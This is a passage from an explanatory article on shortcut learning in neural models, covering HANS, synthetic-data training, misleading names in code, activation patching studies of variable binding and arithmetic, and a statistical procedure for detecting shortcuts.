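| Clause after a verb, such as "said" or "remembered" | 22 → 98 | 99 → 43 |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" or "because" | 50 → 100 | 100 → 3 |
| Passives | 0 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
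| Average of all 15 templates | 12 → 56 | 98 → 73 |

The adverbs and relative clauses show real transfer. BERT learned to reject most of the misleading items without rejecting the correct inferences.

The 98% on clauses after a verb is less impressive because BERT also rejected more than half of the valid inferences. It correctly rejected "The lawyer saw the banker" after "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", but it also tended to reject valid inferences such as "The actors performed" from "The president remembered that the actors performed". After "unless" and "because", it answered "non-entailment" almost every time, so its 100% there is little evidence that it could tell valid inferences from invalid ones.

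The added training examples created a new error on passives. McCoy and colleagues withheld the two passive templates in separate experiments. When they left out the valid passives, the only passives in the added data were reversed ones, all labelled "non-entailment". BERT then rejected every valid passive, although it had accepted them all before. They suggest that it had learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. When they instead left out the reversed passives, BERT accepted every reversed passive. It could have learned to treat a passive premise as a sign of entailment, or it could still have been using the original overlap rule.

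Gardner and colleagues' theory explains how a repair can introduce a cue like this. They also derive that annotators editing existing examples can avoid such cues if, for each feature, the edits change the label about half the time. In edited questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the detectable cues disappeared. Every edit to the IMDb film reviews reversed the label, and the cues were about as common as before. The derivation assumes that edits to different features are independent. Gardner and colleagues consider this unrealistic for human edits, so they treat the result as a guideline.

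### Training on a model's own examples

Developers increasingly train language models on text written by other models, which could strengthen existing shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI to classify sentence pairs and another to write new pairs, then trained the classifier further on the generated pairs. They expected its MNLI score to rise and its HANS score to fall.

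HANS accuracy fell clearly and steadily as synthetic data increased in only one of six starting conditions, where the classifier had first seen 20,000 MNLI examples. It also fell when the classifier had first seen nearly all of MNLI, but not steadily. In most conditions, training on more original MNLI data helped HANS accuracy more, or harmed it less, than training on synthetic data.

The effect may have been so small because full overlap was more common in the synthetic data than in MNLI but hardly more reliable as a cue for entailment. Full overlap appeared in 3.9% of the synthetic entailment pairs, compared with 1.6% in MNLI. The rule that full overlap means entailment was right for 92% of the fully overlapping synthetic pairs, compared with 90% in the MNLI data the researchers used.

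In a control experiment, Zhang and Pavlick made overlap a perfectly reliable cue by selecting synthetic pairs so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. As training continued, accuracy on items where overlap was misleading dropped sharply towards zero. Together with the HANS additions, this shows that changing how well overlap predicts the label can make a model rely on it more or less.

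### When two rules fit the data equally well

Sometimes the training examples contain no evidence against a shortcut. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a simple case called AmbiMath, in which a model learns a function of two numbers from examples of the form

f(y − 2, y + 2) = y

The model could add 2 to the first number or subtract 2 from the second. Both rules fit every training example, so the training loss is the same for both. They differ only on new inputs such as f(17, 5), where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 examples, LLaMA 3.1 8B followed the first rule 65% of the time and the second 35%.

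Gao and colleagues supply the missing information as an instruction about the whole task, which they call a prior. Unlike a learned prior, it comes from the researcher. Their method, Contrastive Prior Steering (CPS), minimises

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

L₀ is the usual loss on the examples. L₊ is the loss when the prompt also contains the correct instruction, such as to use the first number, and L₋ is the loss when it contains the wrong one. The weights λ and γ control how much the two instructions count. Because L₋ is subtracted, training rewards the model for predicting the answer less well after the wrong instruction.

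The table shows accuracy (%) on test prompts that contain no instruction. In the diagnosis task, the model reads an artificial patient history and chooses among five diagnoses. Some histories include an early suggestion, which was correct 70% of the time in training but is always wrong in the last column.

| Training method | AmbiMath, first number correct | AmbiMath, second number correct | Diagnosis, no suggestion | Diagnosis, wrong suggestion |
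|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 34.7 | 65.8 | 37.0 |
| With the correct instruction | 54.2 | 51.6 | 64.0 | 43.7 |
| With each instruction, usual loss for both | 60.0 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 40.9 |
| CPS | 96.3 | 100.0 | 68.2 | 45.2 |

On AmbiMath, CPS chose the intended rule almost every time. The method in the third row uses the same prompts and loss weights and differs only in the sign of L₋, so CPS's improvement over it comes from reversing that sign.

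CPS was less successful on diagnosis, where it still lost 23 points when the suggestion was wrong and was only 1.5 points better than including the correct instruction during training. On a toxicity task where words for gender groups can mislead the model, it raised the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.76 to 0.86. In all three tasks, the researchers had to know which cue to warn against.

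### A network that cannot use names

Another approach is to prevent a network from using a cue. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) presents a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, whose answers cannot depend on how interchangeable symbols are named. It processes one copy of the input for each symbol. The copy for `a` marks where `a` occurs and makes all other variables look the same. The network processes every copy with the same weights and combines the copies by averaging.

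Renaming the variables only changes which copy belongs to which name. The weights are shared and the average doesn't depend on the order of the copies, so the calculation is otherwise unchanged. Işık and Li prove that

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

where *M* is the network, *x* the input and *f* any consistent renaming. In other words, renaming the input renames the answer in the same way and changes nothing else.

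They tested it on logical formulas. In propositional logic, the network has to find values that make a formula true, such as "*a* true, *b* false" for "*a* and not *b*". In temporal logic, it has to find a sequence of states over time. To create a misleading cue, they renamed the symbols in the training data so that the symbols' first appearances in the answers always followed the same order.

Each cell gives accuracy and then consistency, both in percent. Consistency is 100% if a model's answers under every renaming of five symbols are the same after the original names are restored, and 0% if they all differ.

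| Model | Training data | Propositional logic | Temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Ordinary | 96 / 76 | 98 / 92 |
| Standard transformer | Fixed name order | 42 / 11 | 34 / 41 |
| Standard transformer, trained with renaming | Fixed name order | 94 / 93 | 98 / 99 |
| Symbol-invariant transformer | Fixed name order | 98 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| GPT-5.2, four solved examples in the prompt | – | 99.7 / 1 | 87 / 78 |

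The standard transformer learned to depend on the order of names when the data allowed it. The new design prevented this, but renaming the symbols during training also removed most of the problem. Işık and Li argue that data alone cannot solve the problem. Their results support this only in that training with renaming does not guarantee perfect consistency. On temporal logic, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

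GPT-5.2's propositional results show that a model can be inconsistent without being wrong. A formula can have many correct solutions, and GPT-5.2 nearly always found one, but which one depended on the names. A network can also be perfectly consistent and wrong every time.

The design isn't yet practical for ordinary code. The computation it requires grows with the number of symbols, and the tests used at most ten, while real programs can have hundreds of local variables. It also can't generate new variable names, which writing code often requires. If it treated every identifier as interchangeable, it would lose the information in good names. It wouldn't necessarily fix swapped arguments, because a model can treat all names alike and still put them in the wrong order.

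### Remedies for misleading names in code

Shen and colleagues tried less drastic remedies with Face/Off, where the task was to summarise a function in one sentence. For the larger models, they changed only the prompt, either adding solved examples with altered names or warning the model that names might be wrong and telling it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Some scores for code with misleading names improved, but no prompt raised them to the level reached with the original names. GPT-3.5-turbo's best result was still below its score on code that already had placeholders, so asking it to ignore the names worked less well than removing them.

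They also fine-tuned three smaller models on code with its original names, with placeholders, or with an equal mixture. The table gives scores for the words that the summaries share with the reference descriptions:

| Model | Names in training | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names | Gap, original to misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
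| | Placeholders | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| | Mixed | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| | Placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| | Mixed | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| | Placeholders | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| | Mixed | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 8.2 |

Training only on placeholders roughly halved the gap but lowered scores by 1 to 2 points on code with its original names. Training on the mixture avoided most of that drop and helped just as much on code with placeholders, but it helped little on code with misleading names.

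We would expect this from the argument about training loss. Half of the examples in the mixture have no informative names, and the names in the other half are nearly always right. A model can learn to use the code when informative names are missing while still relying on names whenever they are present. Only examples whose names conflict with the code would penalise that strategy. Shen and colleagues did not train on such examples, because randomly chosen misleading names would not give the model a stable pattern to learn. Training on conflicting examples, the closest equivalent of the HANS additions, therefore remains untested here.

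Some gap might remain even after ideal training, because good names are useful evidence.

### Data or architecture

The HANS experiments suggest that both the training data and the network's architecture affect whether a model learns shortcuts. SPINN, which receives a parse tree, did somewhat better than ESIM and DA on the misleading subsequence and constituent items, although all three were trained on the same data. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's architecture helped it use that evidence. But the differences were at most 10 points, and BERT's scores varied by more than that between training runs.

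After retraining with the added examples, ESIM scored at least 99% on every part of HANS and SPINN at least 90%. DA, which has no information about word order, scored only 26% on the items where word overlap is misleading. DA was limited by its architecture, like the bag-of-words model trained on PAWS, while the other models had mainly lacked suitable examples.

A successful repair therefore proves that a model can represent the relevant distinction and that its original training had not led it to use that distinction. The model may still not have learned the general rule. It could score 100% on HANS by recognising the thirty templates and the right answer for each, and the results on the withheld passives show how narrow the new rules can be.

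Sentences from outside HANS provide a better test. McCoy and colleagues used comparisons from an earlier study, such as whether one animal being "not more nasty" than another implies the reverse. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. The added training raised BERT's accuracy on misleading items from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. What BERT learned extended beyond the templates, but it worked much better on short sentences, and most HANS items are also short.

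A model that answers correctly may also still encode the information behind the shortcut. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used MDL probes to look for overlap and negation cues in models trained not to rely on them, and found that these cues had become easier to extract.

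## Evidence from inside the network

A network can encode information that it never uses, so an overlap cue extracted from a retrained model may not influence the model's answers. Researchers can use probes to test whether the cue is encoded and activation patching to test whether it affects the answers.

The probes described earlier read a property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and answer. If a probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

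Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in a given activation. Suppose two programs print the value of `a`, but one first sets `a = 8` and the other `a = 3`. Researchers run the network on both programs, then run it on the first again while replacing one activation with its counterpart from the second. If the network's answer changes from 8 to 3, that activation carries information that affects the answer, because nothing else has changed. Renaming a function and checking the output is a similar test, but it changes the input instead of an intermediate step.

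If patching an activation leaves the answer unchanged, the result is harder to interpret, because the value may also reach the output by another route. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits patching with "definitive causal claims", which is too strong. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work showing that results can vary with the inputs and the measure. A successful patch shows that an activation contributes to the answer under particular conditions, but not the whole method the model uses.

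### Information that a network may not use

The variable `result` in the misnamed `compute_max` function from the first section accumulates a total, whereas in a function that found the maximum it would hold the largest value so far. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can recover variables' roles from five language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

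The probes separated variables that had a role from similar variables that lacked it, scoring about 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving the variable a neutral name lowered the score by less than 0.02, so the probes depended little on that name. When the researchers edited the code to remove the role, the probes ranked the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, but still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role.

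Vasson and colleagues then altered activations in the direction associated with a role while models wrote code. This often changed the variables' roles but also tended to break the program. When they counted only changes that left the program passing its tests, these directions had no clear advantage over random ones. Adding a direction throughout a program is a crude intervention, so the models may still use the information in some other way, but the probes alone do not show whether they do.

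The same caution applies to comparisons between probes. A linear probe measures how far an activation lies along a particular direction. Singh, in a 2026 paper for an ACL student workshop, measures the angle between the directions for the NLI label and for lexical overlap in two models with about a billion parameters. If **w** stands for a probe's direction, the angle θ satisfies

cos θ = (**w**_label · **w**_overlap) / (|**w**_label| |**w**_overlap|)

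When the cosine between the overlap direction and the label probe's direction is close to 1, moving an activation towards higher overlap also raises the label probe's score for "entailment". We would then expect more errors where overlap is misleading. When the directions are orthogonal (cosine 0), the same movement leaves the score unchanged.

However, the angle between the overlap and label probes also depends on the examples used to train them. In MNLI, sentence pairs with full overlap are usually labeled entailment, so the two probes may find similar directions even if the model doesn't use overlap. Training the probes on examples where overlap and label vary independently would reduce this problem. Even then, the network's later layers may not use the label probe's direction, so a small angle is a reason to test for a shortcut by intervention.

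### Tracing variables through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, used patching to follow how a network learned to look up variables. This short program has the same form as theirs:

```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

The last line is a query for the value of `c`. Line 5 sets `c` to `b`, line 2 sets `b` to `a`, and line 1 sets `a` to 1, so the answer is 1 after three steps. The other lines are distractors. A rule that takes the number on line 1 also gives 1. If the query were for `f`, the chain would lead through `e` and `d` to 2, but the rule would still give 1.

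The actual programs had 16 assignments and a query, with chains of one to four steps in equal proportions. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 of them. The network started from scratch, so it had no learned prior from English or ordinary code. Its accuracy on new programs rose in three phases, with transitions between them:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
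|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | about 12% | Answered with a digit, but without a systematic way of choosing it |
| 1,200–14,000 | about 56% | Took the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Traced the chain |

In the second phase, the network got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. Five further training runs with different random starts went through the same three phases. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the final accuracy, because a network trained without a tenth of the possible variable-number combinations did about as well.

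Early lines were such a good cue because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. Each line had a 30% chance of assigning a number and a 70% chance of copying an earlier variable. The first line had nothing to copy, so it always contained a number. Copying favoured long chains, with a weight equal to the cube of the chain's length, so a three-step chain had 27 times the weight of a one-step chain. A chain that started early had more chances to grow, and each addition made further growth more likely. Wu and colleagues used the same weights to choose the queried variable.

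The researchers had introduced this weighting to prevent a different shortcut. In early experiments with simpler programs, a network could find the answer by picking the longest chain. The new method produced several long chains per program, so that rule no longer worked, but the early lines were still informative.

The early-line rule was still wrong for 44% of programs, so a better method could still reduce the training loss. MNLI contains few counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic, so abandoning it would have reduced BERT's training loss far less.

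### The early rule survives

To find out how the trained network worked, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched activations from the altered program into the original. One program contained `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and asked for `z`. Patching had an effect at the 8, at the `b` in `q = b`, at the `q` in `z = q`, and finally at the query. The effects appeared in successively later layers, as expected if the network passes the number along the chain.

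Patching individual attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, also showed that one head took part in both the second and third steps of the chain. This suggests that the network reuses a general operation instead of learning each step separately.

But when the answer was on line 1 of a program with two or more steps, the first layer usually copied the number straight to the colon at the end of the query, bypassing the chain. Throughout training, patching the activation at the colon changed the answer in over 80% of cases with the answer on line 1. In these patched runs, the chain still led to the old number, but the model answered with the new number at the colon. The line-2 rule, by contrast, faded after the early phase.

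Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its general method on top of the line-1 rule and overrides that rule only when necessary. Patching clearly shows that both routes exist in the final network. It is weaker evidence that the general method reuses parts of the older rule, and it doesn't show what determines which route the network follows.

The surviving rule caused no visible problem on the ordinary test programs, where accuracy exceeded 99.9%. When tested on programs of 2 to 25 lines, the network did well if the answer was on line 2 or later. For answers on line 1, which had been the easiest position to learn, accuracy fell sharply when the program had fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. Similarly, the network could trace chains of up to 13 steps, far longer than any in training, unless the answer was on one of the first two lines.

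This study also illustrates how a failed probe can mislead. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all 26 possible variables from the activation at the end of each line. The best probe recovered the complete list only 9% of the time and recovered 31% of the values of assigned variables. The researchers suggest that the network tracks only the values it needs. But information flows only from left to right and the query comes last, so activations on earlier lines cannot depend on which variable is queried. More likely, each line holds its own variable's value and no single position holds them all.

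Probes were more useful when combined with patching. The researchers used these classifiers to find which parts of the activations predicted numbers and which predicted variable names, then swapped only those parts between programs. The swaps had the intended effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names, so the network did use the information the classifiers found.

### Varied data and general methods

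Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated when small networks learn a general method. Their networks saw one example of a pattern and had to complete a second example of it. After "dog cup cup", "pen hat" should continue with "hat", while after "dog cup dog" it should continue with "pen". The experiments used arbitrary symbols instead of words.

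Researchers tested whether a network represented the pattern separately from the symbols by replacing its average activation for one pattern with the average for another. The flip rate is how often this made the network give the answer that the other pattern required. When a network first reached 95% accuracy, the flip rate was 5% with 100 symbols and two patterns, and 95% with ten patterns. Training the two-pattern network for much longer raised its flip rate sharply, so it appears to have found a statistical solution first and an abstract one later.

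Li and Webb then made some symbols appear only in the first role of a pattern and others only in the second. When every symbol was restricted this way, accuracy on ordinary tests stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero. A network with a small vocabulary failed when the test swapped the symbols' roles. Networks with much larger vocabularies passed even this test, so biased data did not always produce a shortcut.

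A simpler network without attention heads reached a flip rate of 100% when it had enough varied data. Like the retraining experiments on HANS, this result suggests that many architectures can learn the relevant structure if the training examples require it.

### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Large language models can perform a task well without developing a general method for it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" directly. Patching pointed to a small set of neurons, the individual units within a layer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers for a given operation.

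Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when a number is in a certain range. It takes several such rules to produce the answer 158. If one rule favours 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both, and further rules can favour 158 over the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

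They matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules, then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule should apply, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. The remaining rules presumably produced many of the answers that were still correct. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much further, while switching off the same number of unrelated neurons lowered it less.

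The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But the matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support on the problems it got wrong.

Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training. In the earliest copy examined, the same kind of rules already explained most correct answers. The rules developed gradually, and no separate general method replaced them. In the variable-tracing network, by contrast, a general method appeared alongside an early rule.

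"Shortcut" only partly describes this mechanism. Each rule uses a narrow cue, but together the rules use both numbers and the operation and usually give the right result. They still aren't equivalent to the column method children learn, which works for numbers of any length.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the categories of rules themselves and may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise. The models they studied read numbers up to a limit, such as 1,000 in Llama 3, as single tokens. A model that reads each digit separately or writes out its steps might calculate differently.

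### Binding in large language models

Binding, the association of a name with its value or of a person with a property, also uses several methods in large models. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used pairs of texts like these:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
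- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They took the activation at the end of the second question and patched it into the first text. The new answer depends on what the activation contains:

| Information in the patched activation | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the relevant clause, which is second | jam |
| The name in the question, Ann | ale |
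| A pointer to the answer, pie | pie |

This is a directional test inside the network because each explanation predicts a different answer. To check that the patch carried a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers also used second texts whose answer did not occur in the first text. The models did not give that answer, as expected if the patch carried a pointer with nothing to point to.

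With 20 people in the text, position almost completely determined the answer for the first and last clauses. For clauses in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms contributed more. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring clauses, so the position signal had become imprecise. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone.

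Using position in this way is reasonable, though it gets less precise in long lists. It is not necessarily a shortcut, because the model first has to find the clause that mentions the right person. Lost context could cause similar errors in code, but these experiments did not test arguments or variable names in programs.

Abdelsalam and colleagues studied code whose names or comments contradict what it does. They made 45 short Python functions and changed either a word, such as "even" to "odd", or a small part of the code. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted outputs and wrote tests less accurately when the words and code conflicted, and often followed the misleading words. The researchers kept only examples that caused a conflict for at least one model, so the results do not show how common such errors are.

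The changed outputs already show that the models depend on these words, and patching shows where this happens. For output prediction, the influence appeared first at the changed words or code, then at a few tokens in between, and then at the end of the prompt. Patching locates the conflict but does not explain how the model resolves it.

A model can also use a new definition instead of its learned prior. *Context Is King* (2026) describes prompts that give a new order to items that already have a familiar one. When a model reasoned step by step, patching in a different item made it answer with the next item in the new order every time, and with the next item in the familiar order at most 14% of the time. The result is preliminary because the researchers had not yet repeated this part of the analysis with a second model or concept. It suggests that a prompt can change the information a model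 uses, not only its final answer.

### Several methods in one network

Wu and colleagues' network handles some inputs by tracing the chain of variable assignments and others by position. With the same weights, it can follow a chain three times as long as any in its training data, but it may fail on an easier program because the answer is on line 1. Whether the network understands variable assignment therefore has no single useful answer, and it is more precise to specify which inputs it handles by each method.

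The same applies to the language models in earlier sections. A correct answer on one renamed program shows that a model can sometimes follow the code, but it may use a different method on another program. One error caused by a misleading name does not prove that the model lacks a general method, because the name may be a stronger cue that overrides it.

The small networks show that a shortcut can persist after a general method appears, and that near-perfect test accuracy can hide it. They don't show how often this happens in deployed models. Wu and colleagues' network learned a single task from programs whose statistics the researchers controlled, while a deployed model learns from a vast mix of text and is then trained further. Li and Webb say it is unclear how the sequence they observed, from a statistical solution to a general one, would unfold in models trained this way.

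The experiments on pretrained models make it more plausible that methods coexist at larger scale, but the tasks were still short and artificial. The experiments also covered open-weight models, because patching requires access to activations, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

Patching is also harder to interpret in models that reason at length, because they can write down an intermediate value and read it again later. Patching the step that produces the final answer might show only that the model copied a number it had already written. To find out whether a misleading name affected that number, researchers would also have to examine the earlier steps.

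## How to detect a shortcut in a given model

Accuracy can fall on renamed code or rearranged sentences for many reasons. The following procedure helps to establish whether a shortcut is one of them:

1. Name the cue and the wrong answer it would produce.
2. Check that the cue predicts the correct answer in the training data, or in similar data if the training data are secret.
3. Build minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ only in the feature under study, so that the cue and the correct answer part in one member of each pair.
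4. Measure how much accuracy drops when they part.
5. Run a directional test by counting how many of the new errors match the answer the cue suggests.
6. Add a control in which the cue should not matter.
7. Repeat the test with other prompts, training seeds and reasoning settings.

The first step should come before anyone looks at the model's errors, because a person who searches a long list of errors usually finds some pattern.

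### Finding cues in the data

Simple counts are often enough for the second step. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. The three labels are about equally common, so roughly 96% of such pairs are entailments. To find single words that predict a label, they calculated

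PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label)) ]

which is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Cat" turned out to predict contradiction, probably because many SNLI premises describe photographs of dogs.

A partial-input baseline can reveal that such cues exist even if nobody has thought of them. Researchers remove the same part of every training and test example, then train a new classifier on what remains. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses. It labelled 67% of SNLI and 54% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Much of this success comes from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, such as adding a negation to create a contradiction.

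The baseline tests the dataset, and a model trained on the full examples may behave differently. ESIM, one of the models that failed on HANS, scored 93% on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 71% on those it got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that models like ESIM rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But ESIM also used the premise, since it correctly labeled most of the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

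Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models use the premise. They took SNLI examples that a model without the premise, or a simple bag-of-words model, had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field, but follows from the new one, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara.

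When the premise was changed so that a different label became correct, RoBERTa trained on ordinary SNLI gave the new label 73% of the time on average, so it did use the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% on the 50 cases where the label changed from neutral to entailment, one of the six kinds of label change. Cues for "neutral" may have outweighed the new premise in those cases, or the inferences may have been harder.

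A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a partial-input baseline scores poorly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. When the premise contains A, the label is entailment if the hypothesis contains B and contradiction if it contains F. Neither word alone reveals the label, so a baseline that receives only one sentence has to guess, while a model that receives both can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

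They found a milder version of this in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also received the last noun of the premise. Given the noun "camera", for example, it correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. People in SNLI's photographs tend to smile at cameras, so the noun and the hypothesis together predicted the label.

For code, a similar check would give a model the function's name and input but not its body. If the model still predicted most outputs, the benchmark would be a poor test of whether models follow code. The result would be harder to interpret with a prompted model, which might also recognise the function and recall its published output.

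### Changing the answer or changing the cue

The edit in a minimal pair either changes the correct answer and keeps the cue, as when HANS swaps the judge and the actor, or changes the cue and keeps the correct answer, as in consistent renaming. A model that relies on the cue will tend to wrongly keep its answer in the first case and wrongly change it in the second.

A contrast set consists of test items that have been edited slightly so that the answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose that a dataset's creators make these edits by hand. In one example, the original sentence is "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", and the task is to decide which event came first. Replacing the single word "once" with "before" reverses the order.

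Formally, a contrast set C(x) is a sample of inputs x′ with correct answers y′, all within a small distance of the original input x:

C(x) ⊂ {(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}, usually with y′ ≠ y

In practice, experts judge what counts as a small distance. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every member right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be consistent on only 66% of four-member sets, so low consistency can come from scattered mistakes as well as from a shortcut.

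Gardner and colleagues edited test items from ten datasets to make contrast sets, and model performance fell by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work. They advise against choosing edits by whether a particular model fails on them, since the test would then reflect that model's quirks. They also stress that contrast sets can reveal a model's errors near a test item but can't prove that it is right there, because nobody can write every possible edit.

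Metamorphic testing usually relies on edits that preserve the answer. Software engineers developed it for programs whose correct output is hard to establish (the oracle problem). A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3, because sin(x) = sin(π − x). For a code model, a tester can replace a `for` loop with an equivalent `while` loop and check that the model gives the same verdict on whether the program has a security flaw.

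*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that use this method, often under other names such as adversarial attacks or obfuscation. All 45 measure robustness, or how well a model's output withstands input changes that should not affect it. The basic test only compares the outputs before and after a change, so a model that calls every program safe would pass. Testers who know the correct answers should therefore also measure accuracy.

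How a tester chooses the transformation also affects the result. Some methods apply one fixed change to each program, while others search through many changes for those that make the model fail. A search can find a renaming that causes an error, but its failure rate doesn't estimate how often an ordinary renaming would.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers ask a model to predict the outputs of 200 newly written functions, first with accurate names and then with misleading ones. To find the output each misleading name suggests, they run a function that matches the misleading name. They choose inputs for which that output differs from the correct one.

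| | Correct with misleading name | Wrong with misleading name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with original name | 142 | 28 | 170 |
| Wrong with original name | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. McNemar's test asks whether chance could plausibly explain the drop. It ignores the 164 functions on which the model was right both times or wrong both times, and uses only the 36 on which the result changed. If renaming made no difference, a change from right to wrong would be as likely as one from wrong to right, so the split should be about 18 to 18. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 is

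p = 2 × [C(36, 0) + C(36, 1) + … + C(36, 8)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.001

where C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k functions from 36. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. The size of the drop is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 percentage points.

Smaller effects take more functions to detect. Spiess and colleagues tested 14 models on up to 800 programs each and compared the results with McNemar's test. After renaming, every drop of more than 3 points was statistically reliable at the 5% level, and no smaller drop was.

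McNemar's test doesn't show why the answers changed. Suppose 19 of the 28 new errors match the output that the misleading name suggests. Some of these matches could be accidental, particularly if many functions return common values such as 0 or `True`. The researchers can estimate how many by giving the same functions placeholder names and counting how often the model still produces the output the misleading name suggests. If it does so for 3 of the 200 functions with placeholder names and 22 with misleading names, the misleading names are the likely cause of most of the matches.

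The placeholders also help divide up the drop. If accuracy with them is 82%, the model loses 3 points without the accurate names and another 7 with misleading ones. The other 9 new errors, which do not match the names, need a different explanation, such as confusion between variables.

The test should include the 30 functions that the model got wrong at first. A model that samples its answers will change some of them when asked again, even if the input is the same. If the test includes only functions that the model first got right, these random changes can only lower the score, and the drop will look like an effect of renaming.

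### Controls and repetition

One type of control applies the same change to a different task, as Shen and colleagues did when they renamed variables whose types were obvious from nearby code. Another makes a different change of similar size to the original task, such as inserting an unused statement. If the insertion causes as many errors as misleading names do, the model may be sensitive to any unusual code.

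Repeated tests should cover the source of variation in the results. For a fine-tuned classifier, that means training it several times, since BERT's HANS scores varied so much between runs. For a prompted model, it means using several prompt wordings and recording the reasoning setting. GPT-5.2's performance dropped when only the prompt changed, so a renaming test with one prompt could be misleading.

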